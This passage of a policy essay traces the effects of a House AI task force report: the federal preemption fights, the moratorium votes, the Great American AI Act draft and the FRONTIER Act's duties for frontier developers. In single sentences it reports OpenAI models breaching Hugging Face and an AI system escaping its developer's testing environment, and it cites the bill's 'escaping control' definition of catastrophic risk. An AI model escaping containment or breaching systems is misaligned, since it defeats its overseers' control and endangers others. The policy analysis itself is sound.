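Experts can also be slow to recognize rapid growth. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, a paper on AI regulation in general, points out that some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because it still had fewer cases than flu. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency also predicted that solar power would level off, but it kept growing by about 25 percent a year. The task force members may have made a similar mistake about cyberattacks, since they described what models could do in 2024 and gave little attention to how fast those abilities were changing.

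Another objection is that a general-purpose model does not belong to any sector. The same model can tutor a child, check a contract and write code for a cyberattack. The FDA can examine a medical device that uses the model, and a bank examiner can examine a lending tool, but neither has any reason to find out whether the model could help a terrorist. Obernolte's argument that risk depends on use works well for the device and the lending tool, because a regulated business is responsible for each. It works less well for a terrorist attack, because no regulated business is responsible and criminal law usually applies only after the attack has happened.

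This gap strengthens Amina Fazlullah's case for requiring safety measures before release. The Center for AI Policy went further and wanted Congress to create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Administration that could write its own binding rules. The center complained in *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety*, a summary of Green-Lowe's January 2025 article for The Hill, that two years of deliberation had produced analysis when the country needed "decisive action".

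NTIA had proposed one option between creating a new regulator and simply waiting. The government would collect evidence on specific risks and set thresholds for each, so that officials would know in advance when to act. If a model passed a threshold, the response could include restricting its weights. The task force told Congress to keep monitoring open models, but the Center for AI Policy found too little detail in the report on how or when any new rules would follow. The evidence in 2024 was a fair reason to leave open-weight models unrestricted, but not to put off deciding what evidence would justify restrictions.

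The government faced this problem in June 2026, when it concluded that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models could not prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. The Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, and the models went offline. In an opinion piece his office posted later that year, Rep. Ted Lieu called export control "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". He complained that the government still had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected people worldwide.

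## What effect has the report had on law and policy?

Since the report came out, Congress has argued more about federal preemption than about almost any other part of AI policy. The report has a chapter on preemption, and the House voted on the issue within five months.

### The preemption chapter

Federal law can set a *floor* or a *ceiling* for the states. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage. A ceiling stops them from going further. In 1976, for example, Congress barred states from adding their own safety requirements for many medical devices. If Congress required lenders to test their AI tools once a year and one state required a test every three months, lenders in that state would have to test four times a year under a floor but only once under a ceiling.

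The members found that Congress could combine these approaches, overriding the states on some subjects and leaving other subjects to them. They also found that a preemption law needs definitions suited to its purpose. If Congress stopped states from regulating "automated decision systems", for example, a loose definition could also cover the credit scores that banks have used for decades.

Supporters of uniform rules argue that developers sell the same model in every state and cannot sensibly train 50 versions of it. A large company can hire lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules, but a start-up may not be able to. If one big state sets strict rules, companies may follow them everywhere, and that state's legislature would then in effect govern people who had no vote in electing it.

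The case for state laws is that states can act while Congress is stuck, other states and Congress can learn from the results, and a bad state law does less damage than a bad national one. In September 2025, for example, California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. There was no comparable federal law, and members of Congress later borrowed from SB 53.

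Congress could also impose a *moratorium*, a period in which states may not pass or enforce certain AI laws. The members discussed one tied to a "learning period", in which lawmakers would watch the technology develop before writing permanent rules. They were cautious about the idea and did not recommend it. A moratorium would remove state protections immediately, even though Congress might never pass federal rules to replace them.

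The report's chapter on preemption made only one recommendation, which was to study existing AI regulations. This was a sensible first step, since Congress can't judge which rules preemption would remove until it knows which rules exist. Congress does not appear to have commissioned the study.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. States could still have enforced general laws that treat AI like any other technology. Obernolte supported the moratorium, arguing that Congress rather than 50 state legislatures should write the rules for a national market.

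Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress to oppose the bill's ten-year pause on state AI laws. They objected mainly that the bill would block these laws without putting federal protections in their place. Supporters replied that the pause would give Congress time to write such protections, but its length would also have removed much of the pressure to do so.

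Of the task force members still in the House, all 11 Republicans voted for the budget bill that contained the moratorium, and all the Democrats voted against it. These votes are weak evidence of the members' views on AI, because the bill was mostly about taxes and spending.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt more state laws, but Blackburn abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz also voted for removal once the compromise had failed.

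### The White House against the states

By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They considered adding it to the annual defense bill but could not get enough support. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

The order created a team of Justice Department lawyers whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, much as Cruz had tried to do by statute. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify those laws. That review is the closest thing to the study the task force wanted, but it is a poor substitute because it looks for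 state laws to challenge rather than neutrally surveying federal and state rules.

Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objected that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right, because an executive order directs federal officials, and a state law stays in force until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. But the federal government can still make a law expensive for a state to keep.

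In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts recognize implied preemption, for instance when a company cannot obey both a state law and a federal one. But the commission proposed to find that conflict in a general consumer-protection statute that Congress wrote long before modern AI. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

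Colorado might have provided a test, because Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 act, which was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. But in May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based mainly on notice. EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's governor had wanted to revise the act since signing it, and legislators had already delayed it once.

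### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte returned to preemption with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had not served on the task force. On June 4, 2026, they published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Members circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill.

The draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity, research and frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it would have required developers of frontier models to disclose information about those models and obtain a form of outside audit. In exchange, states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to the text quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still have regulated how people use AI, according to Broadband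 Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For example, a state could have punished a landlord for using a biased screening tool but could not have told the tool's developer how to build it.

The draft's preemption was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and it came with federal duties. But Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The consumer group Public Knowledge thought the draft would stop states from passing even light transparency rules. The White House, by contrast, was wary of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

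The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu co-chaired, opposed the draft within hours. The task force's two leaders were now on different sides of the main House bill, although they had introduced a bill together in April.

The sponsors answered that they had published a draft to get criticism. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, later said he had supported the draft in order to develop a better bill.

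### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer's duties under the bill depend on its size. Each group in the table below must also meet the duties of the groups above it.

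| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, measured over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an independent audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from models in internal use |
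| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, measured over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess continuously whether the company controls catastrophic risk well enough |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Providing information that is already publicly available does not count.

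The outside assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. This avoids banning every useful model that carries some danger, but the comparison would be very difficult. The assessors might have to weigh, for example, faster drug research and higher productivity against a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic, when nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk with much confidence.

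If the assessors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. An order would last 90 days if supported by a full written finding and 45 days otherwise. The secretary could renew a 90-day order only on a new finding. The developer could challenge an order before the agency and then in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This limit would presumably have ruled out the export-control directive that took two Anthropic models offline in June. The bill would also provide some of the intermediate powers that Lieu complained the government lacked, though he was not among its six original sponsors.

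Companies that break the reporting and audit rules face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company that broke one rule for a month would owe up to $30 million, or 0.3 percent of the $10 billion a developer must have spent on AI to count as very large. Ignoring an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day and could be a crime if willful.

One weakness of outside assessment is that each developer would choose and pay its own assessor, as banks did with the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill tries to address this by licensing the assessors and having the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on their independence. The thresholds are another weakness. According to the summary, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise them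 by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress might have to change the law to cover it.

The sponsors made some concessions on state law. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its targets include California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. States would keep their rules on privacy, children's safety and the use of AI. The summary does not mention the draft's three-year limit, so the bill may override fewer state laws than the draft would have, but for longer.

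The change won over Public Knowledge, which called the FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. ARI still wanted what it called critical changes, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

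In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte defended the FRONTIER Act as giving developers "clear rules of the road". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that it would apply to a handful of companies and spare start-ups. Subramanyam conceded that it was "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass.

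On November 19, Trahan published a summary of an updated version with "floor preemption", meaning that the federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does but leave more protective ones in place. This would largely answer Carson's objection, but it would give up much of the uniformity that made the bill attractive to Republicans and developers. Courts or officials would also have to decide which law is more protective when, for instance, a state requires audits twice as often as the federal act but lets companies use unlicensed auditors.

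### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was further behind. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed only that the House had referred it to two committees. In September, Trahan and Don Beyer, who had served on the task force, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately. None of the 11 bills appears to have had a floor vote by early December, and Congress had still not passed a statute overriding state AI laws.

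Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, as *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) noted. Their majority should make floor preemption, which sets federal minimum standards but lets states go further, easier to pass than a ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules. Trump could still veto a floor preemption bill.

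### How much of this is due to the report?

The best evidence of the report's influence would be a law, bill or official document that cites it as a basis. A task force member's later work on one of its ideas is weaker evidence, because many members held the same ideas before they joined. A bill's resemblance to the report is little evidence of influence, especially if the bill is older.

By this standard, the evidence of the report's influence is strongest for the bill that Lieu and Obernolte introduced in April 2026. The two led the task force and wrote the bill, and Lieu's office described the task force's work when announcing it. But they had sponsored AI legislation together before the report, so they might have written a joint bill without it.

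The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR, the shared pool of computing power for researchers, permanent by law. The report names the act, according to Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024), but did not prompt it. Members had introduced the bill in July 2023, seven months before the task force existed. Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced it in March 2025, and it does not appear to have become law. The report may have helped sustain support for the idea, and the National Science Foundation has continued the NAIRR pilot without the act.

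The evidence is similar for CAISI, the federal office that tests advanced AI models. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the office in law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close. The bill fits the task force's interest in better testing at NIST. However, in 2024, before the report came out, committees in both chambers had already approved bills to establish such an office.

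The task force recommended making sure that victims of synthetic content have the tools they need, and in May 2025 the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The act also requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. It very probably would have become law without the task force, since the Senate had passed the bill two weeks before the report appeared and the House later approved it by 409 votes to 2. The act does not give victims a right to sue the person who made the image. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would do so, and its House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, served on the task force. The Senate passed that bill in July 2024 and again in January 2026, but the House does not appear to have passed it.

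In September 2026 the House also passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. The task force had made much the same point about who should pay, but by 2026 rising power bills had given members of Congress a good reason to support the bill regardless of the report. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, expected no early vote on AI regulation itself.

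The report seems to have influenced the FRONTIER Act less than recent events did. Two of the bill's six original sponsors, Obernolte and Franklin, served on the task force, but neither the sponsors' announcement nor their official summary mentions the report. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's SB 53. The bill would also create a new federal office to oversee frontier models as such, whereas the report favored sectoral regulators. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

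Congress has passed no broad AI law, but this is weak evidence of the report's influence because Congress had passed none before the report either. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* described quick action as unlikely when the report came out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the incoming Republican majority had also taken their positions before the task force gave its advice.
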